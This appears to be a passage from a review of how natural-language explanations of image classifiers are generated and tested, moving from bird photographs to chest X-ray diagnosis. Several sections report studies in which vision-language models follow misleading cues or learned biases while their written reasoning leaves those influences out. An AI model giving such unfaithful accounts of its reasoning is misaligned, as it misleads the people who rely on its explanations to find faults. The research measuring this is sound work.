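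Text-To-Concept would choose "rippled water", because it is more similar to the photograph. FaithTrace would choose "red eye". A step of 0.1 toward "red eye" changes the features to (3.08, 3.94) and raises the logit from 10 to 10.1, while the same step toward "rippled water" lowers it to 9.9. (With two features there are only two possible directions, so the scores differ only in sign. Real feature vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the scores vary in size too.)

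In the same example, "rippled water" gets a negative influence score even though the water contributed 4 of the 10 points in the grebe's logit. Cosine similarity depends only on the proportions of the features, so making the photograph more watery also makes it less red-eyed, and the red eye counts more toward the logit. The influence score measures whether a shift toward a phrase would raise the logit. This is a weakness because someone who asks why the photograph got its label usually wants to know what the features contributed as they were.

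### Scoring well on its own measure

Yamauchi and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, every method chose from the same bank of 130 short phrases. The table gives the share of top-ranked phrases with a negative influence score, meaning that a shift toward the phrase would lower the logit it is supposed to explain. The DINO networks learned their features without labels.

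| Classifier | Random phrase | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.0% | 43.8% | 30.9% | 3.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 39.0% | 25.4% | 3.6% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 35.4% | 29.9% | 2.3% |
| ViT | 62.1% | 42.1% | 27.4% | 0.7% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 78.7% | 48.7% | 62.5% | 4.2% |

FaithTrace was almost certain to score best in this comparison, because it ranks the phrases by the same score that the table reports. Its top phrase can have a negative score only if all 130 phrases do. The 3.6% for ResNet-50 is therefore the share of photographs for which the bank contained no phrase with a positive score, and it depends more on the bank than on the method. The columns for the other methods are more informative, because they show that the phrase most similar to a photograph often points in a direction that doesn't raise the logit.

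A second measure takes larger steps, of up to 32% of the feature vector's length, and tracks the predicted class's lead over its closest competitor, converted to a confidence between 0 and 1. This improves on the first measure because a phrase could raise the logits for western grebe and Clark's grebe equally without explaining why the network chose one over the other. Over six steps on the ResNet-50, moving toward FaithTrace's top three phrases raised the confidence by a total of 0.032, compared with 0.010 for TEXTER's. Moving away from them lowered it by 0.048, compared with 0.022. FaithTrace's phrases again had larger effects than TEXTER's, but the effects were small, perhaps because the confidence was often already close to 1. They were several times larger for photographs that the network had misclassified. This measure is less circular than the first, but it still uses the same directions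 and the same translation from text to features.

That translation is hard to check. Yamauchi and colleagues generated pictures to match the shifted features, and in their examples a shift toward "vibrant blue plumage" brought out blue and feathery textures. This suggests that the directions often correspond roughly to the phrases, but there are too few pictures to establish how often.

FaithTrace is also limited to the phrases in its bank. GPT-3.5 wrote 100 of the 130 phrases from the class name alone, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, wrote the other 30 from the photograph and the predicted class. If the classifier relies on something neither model mentioned, such as a photographer's watermark, FaithTrace can't report it. Some phrases describe things no photograph can show, such as "distinctive ribbit sound", which Text-To-Concept chose for a bullfrog.

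A high share of the random phrases have negative scores, which is odd because the two models were asked for features that help identify the class. The classifier may ignore most of what people would mention, the translation may be too rough, or the scores may be negative for the same reason as "rippled water" in the grebe example. The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

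Yamauchi and colleagues object to tests that cover parts of the image, such as the one Wojciechowski and colleagues used, because testing "snake body" and testing "scaly texture" would cover almost the same pixels. The objection is fair, and a measure based on features can in principle distinguish the two. But a covering test changes the photograph itself, so it does not depend on how CLIP represents a phrase.

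FaithTrace looks most useful for finding possible causes of a classifier's mistakes, which can then be tested. In one photograph, a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron. Text-To-Concept and TEXTER produced phrases such as "bird in motion", which would fit almost any bird. FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat", and most of the training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands. One could test this explanation without CLIP or a bank of phrases by pasting the same jay onto a lawn and checking whether the heron's score falls.

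## How can the accuracy of an explanation be tested?

Someone who knows the subject can check whether an explanation is correct by comparing it with the image. Checking whether it is faithful usually requires experiments on the classifier. Many papers instead report automatic scores, which take less work but don't measure correctness or faithfulness very well.

### Matching a reference sentence

Suppose a person described a western grebe with the words "this bird has a long white neck and a red eye", and two systems produce these sentences:

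- "this bird has a long white neck and a black eye"
- "the black cap reaches below its eye"

The first sentence gets the eye colour wrong, but ten of its eleven words match the reference. Only one of the seven words in the second sentence matches, although that sentence may well be true and gives the better reason for choosing western over Clark's grebe. Real word-overlap scores are more refined than this count, but they are also low for good reasons that nobody wrote down. Collecting more reference sentences helps with that problem, but a sentence with the wrong eye colour can still score high.

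In *e-ViL*, Kayser and colleagues (2021) measured how well such scores agree with human judgments. They ran four systems on three datasets: Park and colleagues' VQA-X; e-SNLI-VE, in which a system decides whether a picture supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open; and VCR, whose questions about film stills require common sense. For each system and dataset, they took 300 cases that the system had answered correctly. Three crowd workers per case answered the question themselves, then judged whether the explanation justified the answer. "Yes" counted as 1, "weak yes" as 2/3, "weak no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0.

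The table gives rank correlations between these ratings and the automatic scores for 3,566 explanations. BERTScore compares words by their representations in a language model, so it can give credit for synonyms.

| Score | All | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| CIDEr | 0.245 | 0.404 | 0.133 | 0.093 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
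| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |

Even the best overall correlation is low. The scores do worst on VCR, where explanations are often speculative and a wider range of them can be correct. For example, one person might say a girl in a picture is happy because she has a big smile, and another because her team just scored a goal. Some of the disagreement may come from the raters, since only three people rated each explanation. Averages over hundreds of sentences are probably more reliable than scores for single sentences.

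The human ratings also reflect more than correctness, because a sentence can justify an answer well or badly for several reasons. But the workers could also tick specific faults, and they marked 16% to 25% of the explanations as untrue to the image, depending on the system. All of these explanations came with correct answers.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022), a master's thesis made public in 2023, shows that the picture can matter little to these scores. Ambsdorf retrained the explanation-writing part of the best e-ViL system on the answer alone, without the picture or the question. On VQA-X, this version reached 81% of the original system's METEOR score and 95% of its BERTScore. Another version, given the question and the answer but no picture, scored 21.6 on METEOR, compared with 20.6 for Ambsdorf's own copy of the full system.

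### Matching the image

Comparing the text with the picture removes the need for a reference. CLIP-Score does this with the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the two:

$$s(x,t)=\cos\big(E_{\text{img}}(x),\,E_{\text{text}}(t)\big)$$

The CLIP-Score formula uses the image $x$ and the text $t$, but not the label or the classifier. A phrase describing anything prominent in the image can therefore score well, a weakness CLIP-Score shares with Text-To-Concept.

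Yamauchi and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch, with seeds in the lower part of the picture. Two methods that rely on CLIP similarity produced "birdseed" and "feeding on ground" as explanations for the label. Both phrases fit the picture, but they would fit a sparrow at the same feeder just as well. The score for "birdseed" would also have been the same if the classifier had labeled the bird a sparrow. FaithTrace produced "orange mottled plumage", which does help to identify a brambling.

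The most direct test of correctness is still to have people check each phrase against the photograph, as Hendricks did with the bird sentences. Someone who knows the similar species also has to judge whether the features mentioned distinguish the bird from them.

### Predicting the label from the explanation

An explanation that describes how a model reached its output should help a reader predict that output. Researchers call this property simulatability. In the usual test, the reader sees the input and the explanation and predicts the model's answer, which may differ from the correct one.

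An explanation can succeed just by giving away the label, as in Park and colleagues' guessing test. An example is "it looks exactly like a western grebe."

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, corrected for this by having the reader make two more predictions, one from the input alone and one from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone is enough to predict the label, it counts as leaking. Each explanation then gets a gain of 1 if it turned a wrong prediction from the input into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The adjusted score averages the gains within each group and then gives the two groups equal weight:

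$$\text{LAS}=\tfrac12\big(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}}+\text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\big)$$

In an invented example, a classifier labels 100 photographs as western or Clark's grebes. Ninety of the explanations include the species name. The other ten are unhelpful. For example, one reads "it has a bright bill" for a bird the classifier labeled a western grebe, although Clark's grebe has the brighter bill.

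| Explanations | Number | Right from photo alone | Right from photo and explanation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 81 | 90 | +0.10 |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 7 | 5 | −0.20 |
| All | 100 | 88 | 95 | +0.07 |

Readers predict 95% of the labels from these explanations, so the explanations look excellent by plain accuracy. The adjusted score is (0.10 − 0.20)/2, or −0.05, because the ten explanations that don't give the label away count as much, as a group, as the ninety that do.

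The correction is only partial. The gain of 0.10 in the leaking group comes entirely from repeating the label. If every explanation repeated the label, the non-leaking group would be empty and the score undefined. Discarding all leaking explanations would be no better, because good explanations often leak too. Hase and colleagues estimated that human explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one of their datasets and 97% in the other.

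The experiments used text without images, with a language model in place of a human reader. On common-sense questions, the language model predicted correctly 92.3% of the time with explanations from a model that answered first and then explained, and 90.1% of the time with human explanations. After adjustment for explanations that leaked the answer, the human explanations scored 14.7 points and the model-generated ones −1.3. BLEU did not correlate with the adjusted score. Crowd workers gave slightly higher ratings to explanations that leaked the answer (3.21 against 3.02 out of 5 on one dataset, 2.58 against 2.44 on the other), so plausibility ratings may partly measure leakage. The language model is a rough substitute for a person, because when three of the researchers took the reader's role, their gains for individual explanations had a correlation of only 0.29 with the language model's.

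Even a high adjusted score would not show that an explanation is faithful. If beak colour and label usually go together, a reader can predict the label from a sentence about the beak, even if the classifier ignores beaks. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed a harder variant, in which people use the explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions, so an explanation that repeats the original label helps them much less.

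### Comparing what the answer and the explanation depend on

The first measure in Ambsdorf's benchmark, Attribution-Similarity, estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the system's answer and to its explanation, then compares the two patterns. A value of 1 means they match, and 0.5 means they are unrelated. In the thesis's example, a system uses the players and the net to answer "tennis", but only the rackets to write the explanation "They are holding tennis rackets".

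The other two measures use the features that mattered most for writing the explanation. To test what the thesis calls comprehensiveness, the program deletes these features, and the probability of the answer should fall sharply. To test sufficiency, the program keeps only these features, and the probability should hardly fall.

To test the measures, Ambsdorf built versions of the e-ViL system that were expected to differ in faithfulness. One version generated its explanations only from the internal features that the answering part computed, and was expected to be the most faithful. Another received only the text of the question and answer, and was expected to be the least faithful. On e-SNLI-VE, Attribution-Similarity for the text input was higher for the first version (0.65) than for the second (0.45), as expected, but on VQA-X it was lower (0.49 compared with 0.60). The version expected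 to be the least faithful also had the best sufficiency for text on both datasets, and the three measures did not correlate with one another.

Either the measures or the expectations were wrong, and the experiment cannot show which because nobody knew how faithful any version was. The measures also compare the inputs that influenced the writing, not the meaning of the sentence, so a sentence about something unrelated could score well.

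### Removing the evidence

A more direct way to test faithfulness is to cover the region that an explanation cites, as Wojciechowski and colleagues did. If $m_t$ is the region that phrase $t$ describes, the drop in the class's logit is

$$\Delta_t=S_c(x)-S_c(x\text{ without }m_t)$$

In the snake example from Yamauchi and colleagues, $\Delta_t$ is almost the same for "snake body" and "scaly texture", whether the classifier relies on the curved outline or on the scales. To find out which feature it relies on, an experimenter would have to change one and keep the other, for example by giving the snake smooth skin or putting scales on a handbag. Yamauchi and colleagues add that relationships between features are hard to cover with a patch. On a western grebe, the black cap extends below the eye, and any patch that hides this relationship also hides the eye or part of the cap.

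Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, used an image editor to remove one object and fill in the background. They made 2,841 pairs of pictures with multiple-choice questions and 2,466 pairs with statements to judge. Eight open vision-language models answered for both pictures in each pair, and either explained the answer afterward or reasoned in writing first. The researchers measured how far the answer probabilities moved:

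$$D=\tfrac12\sum_k |p_k-p'_k|$$

If "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and "no" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, $D$ is 0.3. A faithful explanation should be more likely to mention the object when $D$ is large. These are the average correlations:

| Task | Explained after answering | Reasoned before answering |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.303 | 0.200 |
| Statements | 0.264 | 0.129 |

All four are positive but weak. When removing the object changed the model's top answer, the explanations mentioned the object in only 34% to 59% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the order.

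A simple pass rate hides how often explanations fail when the answer changes. Menzat and colleagues also computed such a rate, counting an explanation as a failure only if the top answer changed and the text left out the object. When Qwen3.5-9B answered the questions before explaining, 313 of its 2,841 answers changed, and the explanations left out the object in 132 of these cases. The pass rate was still 95%, mainly because the other 2,528 cases could not fail.

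Some of the changed answers had nothing to do with the missing object. As a control, the researchers had the editor redraw 500 pictures without removing anything. Qwen3.5-9B still changed its answer in 3.6% of cases when it answered first and 8.0% when it reasoned first, compared with 9.4% and 13.8% when the object was removed. More than a third of the changes when it answered first, and more than half when it reasoned first, might therefore have happened anyway. A faithful explanation can leave out an object that didn't affect the answer, so the share of explanations that mention the object probably understates how faithful they are. The same noise could account for part of the surprising advantage of explaining afterward, when the text can no longer influence the answer.

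### Inserting a cue

Experimenters can also add a cue unrelated to the right answer. If the model switches to the answer the cue suggests, a faithful explanation should give the cue as a reason. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) used this test with 100 questions about which of two objects was closer to the camera. Some cues were in the text, such as the hint "According to me, the answer is (A)" or asterisks around an option. Others were in the picture, such as a printed hint or a thicker box around one object.

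Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, mentioned the cues much more often than the other models, which almost never did. But even they mentioned cues in the picture less often than cues in the text, and hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box. Sometimes an explanation contradicted itself. For example, one model wrote that a refrigerator looked more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer.

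Balasubramanian and colleagues also studied biases that models had learned in training. When the models sorted birds into water birds and land birds, all cited the background fairly often. When they judged whether celebrities had blond hair, which is more common among the women in that dataset, none gave gender as a reason, although many mentioned it. The researchers suspect that models leave out influences that would seem unreasonable, but they have not tested this idea. This evidence is also less direct, because the pictures were not matched pairs that differed only in background or gender.

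*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a model can mention a misleading cue in its explanation and still follow it. The researchers used 50 questions about a polygon's colour, all of which Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, answered correctly without cues. When they added marks to the image that favoured a wrong colour, the model chose that colour 44 times, and 40 of those explanations did not mention the marks. When they also added a misleading text hint, the model chose the wrong colour 49 times, but only six explanations mentioned neither cue.

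The model was wrong more often, but it would seem to have become more trustworthy if judged only by the unmentioned cues. In 35 of the 49 cases, the explanation mentioned only the text hint, even though the marks alone had been enough to mislead the model in most scenes. The pattern varied between models and tasks. On everyday photographs with recoloured objects, adding the hint increased both the errors and the number of unmentioned cues in all four models tested.

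The wording of the hint affected whether the model mentioned it more than whether the model followed it. The model followed the hint in 43 of 49 scenes both when it was plain and when it was attributed to an earlier annotator who might be wrong, but the attribution reduced the number of unmentioned hints from 39 to 5. In another set of 40 scenes, asking the model to give evidence and acknowledge any cues reduced the number of unmentioned cues from six to none, but 39 answers still followed the cue.

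Small tests of newer commercial models gave mixed results. On questions about art style and visual similarity, GPT-6 Luna followed misleading cues in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned them. It followed none in 48 recoloured photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed misleading cues in 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned a cue every time.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation may be incomplete rather than unfaithful when it leaves out a hint. In their experiments, allowing language models to generate more text raised the share of explanations that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that an unmentioned hint can change the answer through the written reasoning, so the reasoning may still be part of the cause.

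*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter view, arguing that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability and that its faithfulness should be tested separately before anyone relies on it. The two positions are compatible, since Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful. The distinction also matters less to someone looking for faults in a classifier, because an explanation that says only that the polygon looks red gives no warning about the marks, however they influenced the answer.

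Showing that the reasoning affected the answer is also difficult. Rahimiakbar and colleagues took 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues and replaced Qwen2.5-VL's reasoning with what it had written for the same picture without cues. Correct answers rose from 3 to 30. But the model got 38 right when given only its earlier answer, and one right when given the reasoning with the answer removed. The remaining reasoning was mostly generic, so more specific observations might have helped. Still, as in the leakage problem, most of the effect could have come from the answer contained in the replacement reasoning.

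## Why are clinical images harder, and how are X-ray diagnoses explained in words?

A chest X-ray often leaves more room for doubt than a photograph of a bird, whose species an expert can usually settle. The same pale area can fit several diseases, and while a bird watcher can check a red eye against the photograph, it takes medical training to see whether a sentence describes that area correctly. Researchers who train programs to explain X-ray diagnoses have mostly used sentences from ordinary hospital reports. These contain clinical reasoning, but radiologists wrote them for other doctors and often knew things that the image does not show.

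### What makes a chest X-ray harder to explain

Much of this research uses MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 chest X-ray images from emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes a released version with 14 labels, such as pneumonia and fracture, for about 227,800 examinations.

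Air looks dark on an X-ray and denser material looks pale, so fluid, infection and collapsed lung can all appear as a pale area, or opacity. One report in the paper describes opacities at the base of both lungs that "could be due to atelectasis [partial lung collapse] but superimposed infection cannot be excluded". The opacities are a good reason to suspect either condition, but they don't explain a choice between them, just as a red eye doesn't distinguish a western grebe from a Clark's grebe.

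The same sentence shows that diagnoses come in degrees of certainty. In the collection's training set, 15,769 examinations are labeled positive for pneumonia and 17,789 are labeled uncertain. An explanation that changes "cannot be excluded" to "shows" can mislead even if it mentions the right finding.

The evidence may be hard to see. In an example from *LLaVA Needs More Knowledge* (Hamza, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024), the radiologist suspected a small effusion because of slight haze in the corner between the ribs and the diaphragm. In other conditions, the evidence is spread out. Edema, or fluid in the lungs, can cast a haze over much of both lungs, leaving no obvious region to draw a box around or to cover in a faithfulness test.

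Sometimes the important observation is that something is absent. A pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, can be an emergency, so radiologists often state that there is none. Johnson and colleagues counted 42,335 examinations with a negative label for pneumothorax and only 9,317 with a positive one. To justify "no pneumothorax", a system would have to describe normal lung all the way to the chest wall.

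Radiologists also use information from outside the image, such as earlier X-rays and symptoms like fever. An opacity that appeared overnight suggests different causes from one that has been there for years. MIMIC-CXR has about 3.5 examinations per patient, according to the review *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (2024). *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) adds patients' vital signs to a classifier's input, but many systems receive only a single image. These systems cannot give the deciding reason for a diagnosis if it came from the patient's history.

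The labels can be wrong. Programs extracted them from the text of the reports, so a positive label for pneumonia means that a radiologist wrote that the patient had it, whether or not a later test confirmed it. (Johnson and colleagues mention a Japanese collection in which CT scans confirmed the labels for lung nodules, but it has only 247 images.) The programs also make mistakes. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) found in *CheXbert* that CheXpert, a rule-based labelling program, labelled "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" as positive for fracture.

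Clinical images are also harder because checking an explanation takes a specialist. Hendricks could pay crowd workers to look for a bird's red belly, but most people cannot tell whether the corner of a lung is hazy on an X-ray. *CXReasonAgent* (2026) argues that text-only explanations make it hard to verify how a conclusion follows from the image, and proposes showing the evidence on the X-ray itself.

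### Finding explanations in old reports

Radiologists often write down their reasons unprompted. A phrase such as "patchy airspace opacities, concerning for aspiration pneumonia" gives the evidence, the diagnosis and the degree of suspicion. *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language* (Kayser, Emde and colleagues, 2022) collected such sentences from the MIMIC-CXR reports to create MIMIC-NLE, the first medical dataset of natural language explanations (NLEs). Models trained on it include the one in *Fool Me Once?*, the 2024 experiment with clinicians.

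Kayser and colleagues used CheXbert, a language model built by Smit and colleagues, to find out which conditions a sentence mentions. CheXbert reads report text and labels each of 14 observations as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. Smit and colleagues first trained it to copy CheXpert's labels for about 190,000 reports. They then trained it further on reports that radiologists had labelled by hand, and on versions of those reports reworded by translating them into German and back.

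On a test set from MIMIC-CXR, CheXbert had an average F1 score of 0.798, compared with 0.743 for CheXpert and 0.805 for one radiologist measured against another. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true labels that are found, and a perfect score is 1. CheXbert was much better than CheXpert at pneumonia (0.835), but slightly worse at lung opacity (0.741) and lung lesion (0.664), two of the labels that MIMIC-NLE treats as evidence.

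Kayser and colleagues filtered the sentences in several steps:

| Step | Sentences left |
|---|---|
| Take the findings and impression sections | 1,383,533 |
| Remove sentences with anonymised data | 1,304,465 |
| Remove history, recommendations and technical remarks | 1,007,002 |
| Keep sentences that fit one of 12 rules | 43,612 |
| Remove duplicates | 39,094 |
| Remove examinations without a frontal image | 38,003 |

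The rules determine which label is the evidence and which is the diagnosis. A report that mentions both consolidation (fluid or other material filling the lung's air spaces) and pneumonia usually gives the consolidation as evidence for the pneumonia. But consolidation and atelectasis can be evidence and diagnosis in one sentence and competing diagnoses in another. Kayser and colleagues worked with a radiologist to map the pairs whose roles are usually clear, and inspected all 121 label combinations that occurred at least 25 times in explanatory sentences. For less clear pairs, the rules also require a keyword such as "suggest", "consistent with" or "worrisome for".

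The resulting dataset has 38,003 image-explanation pairs. Some sentences explain several diagnoses, so there are 44,935 combinations of image, diagnosis and explanation. One of the researchers checked 100 explanations and found that 92 used the extracted evidence to explain the extracted diagnosis. Most of the errors came from CheXbert. This check tested the logic of the sentences, so it doesn't show that they are true of the X-rays.

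The dataset leaves out explanations of negative labels, on the grounds that such labels rarely need reasons specific to the case. A model trained on it therefore doesn't learn to explain why an X-ray shows no pneumothorax.

The filter for patient history removes sentences that contain words such as "prior", "change" and "previous", but "new" isn't on the list. Some of the remaining sentences therefore describe "new" opacities, and models learn to use the word. In two of the five failures that Hamza and colleagues describe, their model generated "a new opacity in the right lower lobe" from a single X-ray, with no earlier image to show whether the opacity was new.

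*CheXPO* (2025) uses explanations written by a language model instead of by radiologists. The language model receives a question, the answer and the report, and writes as if it were a radiologist looking at the image. The prompt bans words such as "reported" and "described", which would reveal that the explanation was based on text. As with the ChatGPT explanations in Uni-NLX, a model trained on this text learns to write as if it had seen visual evidence, although the language model that produced the text had no access to the image.

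### Three baseline models and one clinician

Kayser and colleagues trained three systems on MIMIC-NLE. All use DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, to mark ten conditions as negative, uncertain or positive. A text generator then writes one sentence explaining each diagnosis marked uncertain or positive. It receives the image features, all ten predictions and the name of the diagnosis.

TieNet generates explanations with an LSTM, RATCHET with a transformer designed for X-ray reports, and DPT with GPT-2. In all three, training on the explanations also adjusts the classifier.

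A clinician then rated explanations for 50 X-rays from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). For each X-ray, the clinician saw the sentence from the original report and one from each system, in random order. The AUC in the table is the chance that the classifier scores a random image with a condition higher than a random image without it, so guessing would give 50%.

| Source of the sentence | Clinician's rating | Rated at least as good as the report | Classifier's AUC |
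|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | 3.20 | | |
| RATCHET | 2.90 | 48% | 66.4% |
| DPT | 2.66 | 48% | 62.5% |
| TieNet | 2.60 | 40% | 64.6% |

DenseNet-121 on its own had an AUC of 65.2%. Of the three systems that also learned to explain, one scored slightly higher and two scored lower, but all four are weak classifiers.

The most striking result is the low rating for the original reports, only 3.20. Kayser and colleagues attribute it mainly to disagreement between the clinician and the radiologists who wrote the reports, sometimes because the clinician lacked information about the patient. Some sentences also referred to changes since an earlier X-ray. A model that copied radiologists perfectly would score no higher on this test, so RATCHET's gap of 0.30 is hard to interpret, especially with one rater and 50 cases.

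### Most of the reasons are opacities

Kayser and colleagues also proposed an automatic score called CLEV, for clinical evidence. CheXbert extracts evidence labels from the generated sentence and the original one, and the score is the share of cases in which the labels match exactly. TieNet scored highest at 78.0%, against 74.9% for DPT and 74.7% for RATCHET, even though the clinician rated TieNet lowest.

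The dataset explains this, because most of its explanations cite the same evidence. Of its 38,003 sentences, 29,115 (about 77%) have lung opacity as their only evidence label and 5,842 (about 15%) have none, according to the appendix of the 2022 paper. Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026) point out this imbalance in *WeNLEX*. If the test cases had the same mix, a program that mentioned an opacity in every sentence, without using the X-ray, would score about 77%, and none of the three systems clearly beats that.

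CheXbert's label for an opacity also leaves out most of what makes the opacity informative, such as its location, size and shape, so a faint haze at one lung base and dense patches across both lungs count as the same evidence.

Some sentences without an evidence label, such as "Findings suggesting mild pulmonary vascular congestion", give no finding that a reader could check. Others give a real reason that none of CheXbert's 14 labels covers. One, for example, describes a coarse, net-like pattern towards the bases and edges of the lungs as a sign of fibrosis. Rio-Torto and colleagues removed both kinds from their own experiments because they could not score them, and so lost some good explanations.

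### Retrieving facts from other reports

Hamza and colleagues tried to improve the explanations by giving the generator medical knowledge. They used a program called RadGraph to extract relationships from the MIMIC-CXR reports as triplets, such as "opacities, suggestive of, effusions", which together form a knowledge graph. For a new X-ray, MedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, compares the image with all triplets in a shared space and retrieves the seven closest. The vision-language model LLaVA, trained further on MIMIC-NLE, then writes the explanation with these triplets in its prompt. Retrieving triplets is also safer for privacy than retrieving sentences from other patients' reports, because a triplet contains no details of a case.

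The full system, KG-LLaVA, scored 62.2 on CIDEr, compared with 37.9 for RATCHET, but LLaVA accounts for most of the gain:

| Retrieved text | CIDEr, KG-LLaVA | CIDEr, Med-XPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 17.4 |
| Other explanations | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| Knowledge-graph triplets | 62.2 | 62.7 |

Retrieval greatly improved Med-XPT, a smaller system that uses GPT-2, but it raised KG-LLaVA's score by only 2.1 points, less than the effect of changing the number of triplets. With three triplets, KG-LLaVA scored 58.2, below the version with no retrieval. KG-LLaVA also had a much higher AUC than RATCHET (83.0% against 66.4%). But Hamza and colleagues describe its classifier as using only the image features, so the retrieved facts can't explain the higher AUC.

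The triplets are often too general. In one failure, the program retrieved "opacities suggestive of effusions" five times. The model wrote about an opacity on the right with a little fluid beside the lung, but the radiologist had described patchy opacities at both bases and suspected pneumonia. The triplet would be true for almost any patient, so it doesn't help to decide what this patient's opacities mean.

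A word-for-word match can be uninformative too. In the paper's main example, KG-LLaVA reproduced the radiologist's sentence exactly: "An underlying infectious infiltrate cannot be excluded." The two other systems in the comparison mentioned an opacity in the right lower lobe. Hamza and colleagues count the exact match as the success, but the sentence leaves out where the infiltrate might be and what it looks like.

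### Turning an explanation back into an X-ray

All of these systems learn by imitating radiologists, who had no access to the classifier. In WeNLEX (March 2026), Rio-Torto and colleagues instead tried to tie the explanation to the classifier. They reasoned that if an explanation contains what the classifier detected, it should be possible to use it to make an image that the classifier treats like the original.

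The system first represents an explanation as an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that stands for a sentence. An encoder computes this embedding from the classifier's features, all of its predictions and the name of the diagnosis. An image generator turns the embedding into a small greyscale picture, and the classifier processes that picture like any other X-ray. A decoder turns the embedding into words, but only after training, when someone uses the system.

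Embeddings change smoothly, so training can use ordinary backpropagation instead of REINFORCE, which the 2016 bird generator needed. Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira had already trained on embeddings two years earlier, in *Parameter-Efficient Generation of Natural Language Explanations for Chest X-ray Classification* (2024), but they still needed a reference explanation for every case.

Training combines three losses. The reconstruction loss compares the classifier's features for the original X-ray $x$ with those for the generated pictures:

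$$L_{\text{recons}}=\Big\lVert \phi(x)-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\phi\big(G(\hat e_j)\big)\Big\rVert_2$$

Here $\phi$ gives the features at an intermediate layer of the classifier, $G$ is the image generator, and $\hat e_j$ is the embedding for diagnosis $j$ of $n$. The formula averages over diagnoses because the features of one X-ray may reflect both pneumonia and an effusion. However, the average can hide errors. If a feature has the value 5 in the original image and 2 and 8 in the two generated images, the loss for that feature is zero although neither generated image matches the original.

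The classification loss penalizes any difference between the classifier's prediction for that diagnosis on each generated picture and its prediction on the original, even if the original prediction was wrong. This is a clear advantage over imitation, because an explanation of a wrong prediction should lead the classifier to the same wrong prediction.

The plausibility loss makes the embeddings resemble those of real explanations. For each diagnosis, the system stores the embeddings of a few sentences from MIMIC-NLE and measures the maximum mean discrepancy between the generated set and the stored set:

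$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(\hat e_i,\hat e_j)+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(e_i,e_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(\hat e_i,e_j)$$

In this formula, $m$ is the number of generated embeddings $\hat e$, $n$ is now the number of stored embeddings $e$, and $k$ is a similarity that is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. Suppose there are two stored sentences with a similarity of 0. The result is 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 if two generated explanations both match the first sentence, and 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 if each matches a different one. Minimizing the loss therefore pushes the generated explanations to cover the same range of sentences that radiologists write, without using information about which sentence belongs to which X-ray.

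Five stored sentences per diagnosis were enough, since ten or twenty made little difference, while two gave less varied text. The sentences mostly set the style, though, because the encoder and decoder had already been trained on many radiology reports from other sources.

### Are the explanations faithful?

Rio-Torto and colleagues trained WeNLEX both with a frozen classifier and with one that was trained at the same time. They compared it with their 2024 system, which learns from a reference explanation for every case. Several tests use CheXagent, a vision-language model for chest X-rays. In the covering test, CheXagent draws boxes around what an explanation describes, and the program blacks them out.

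| Measure | Supervised system | WeNLEX, frozen classifier | WeNLEX, trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's AUC | 64.1% | 65.1% | 67.3% |
| Text mentions the evidence the classifier predicted (F1, out of 100) | 10.4 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| Predictions changed by covering the evidence | 97.6% | 91.5% | 95.7% |
| Size of the change in the diagnosis score | 0.565 | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| CheXagent finds the diagnosis in the text | 90.0% | 90.5% | 91.2% |

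The AUC rose from 65.13% to 67.34%, a gain of 2.21 percentage points, which the paper's abstract gives as 2.21%. Rio-Torto and colleagues conclude that adding explanations can improve a classifier. The result is encouraging, but the paper doesn't report a range over repeated runs, and the performance of Kayser and colleagues' systems rose or fell by similar amounts.

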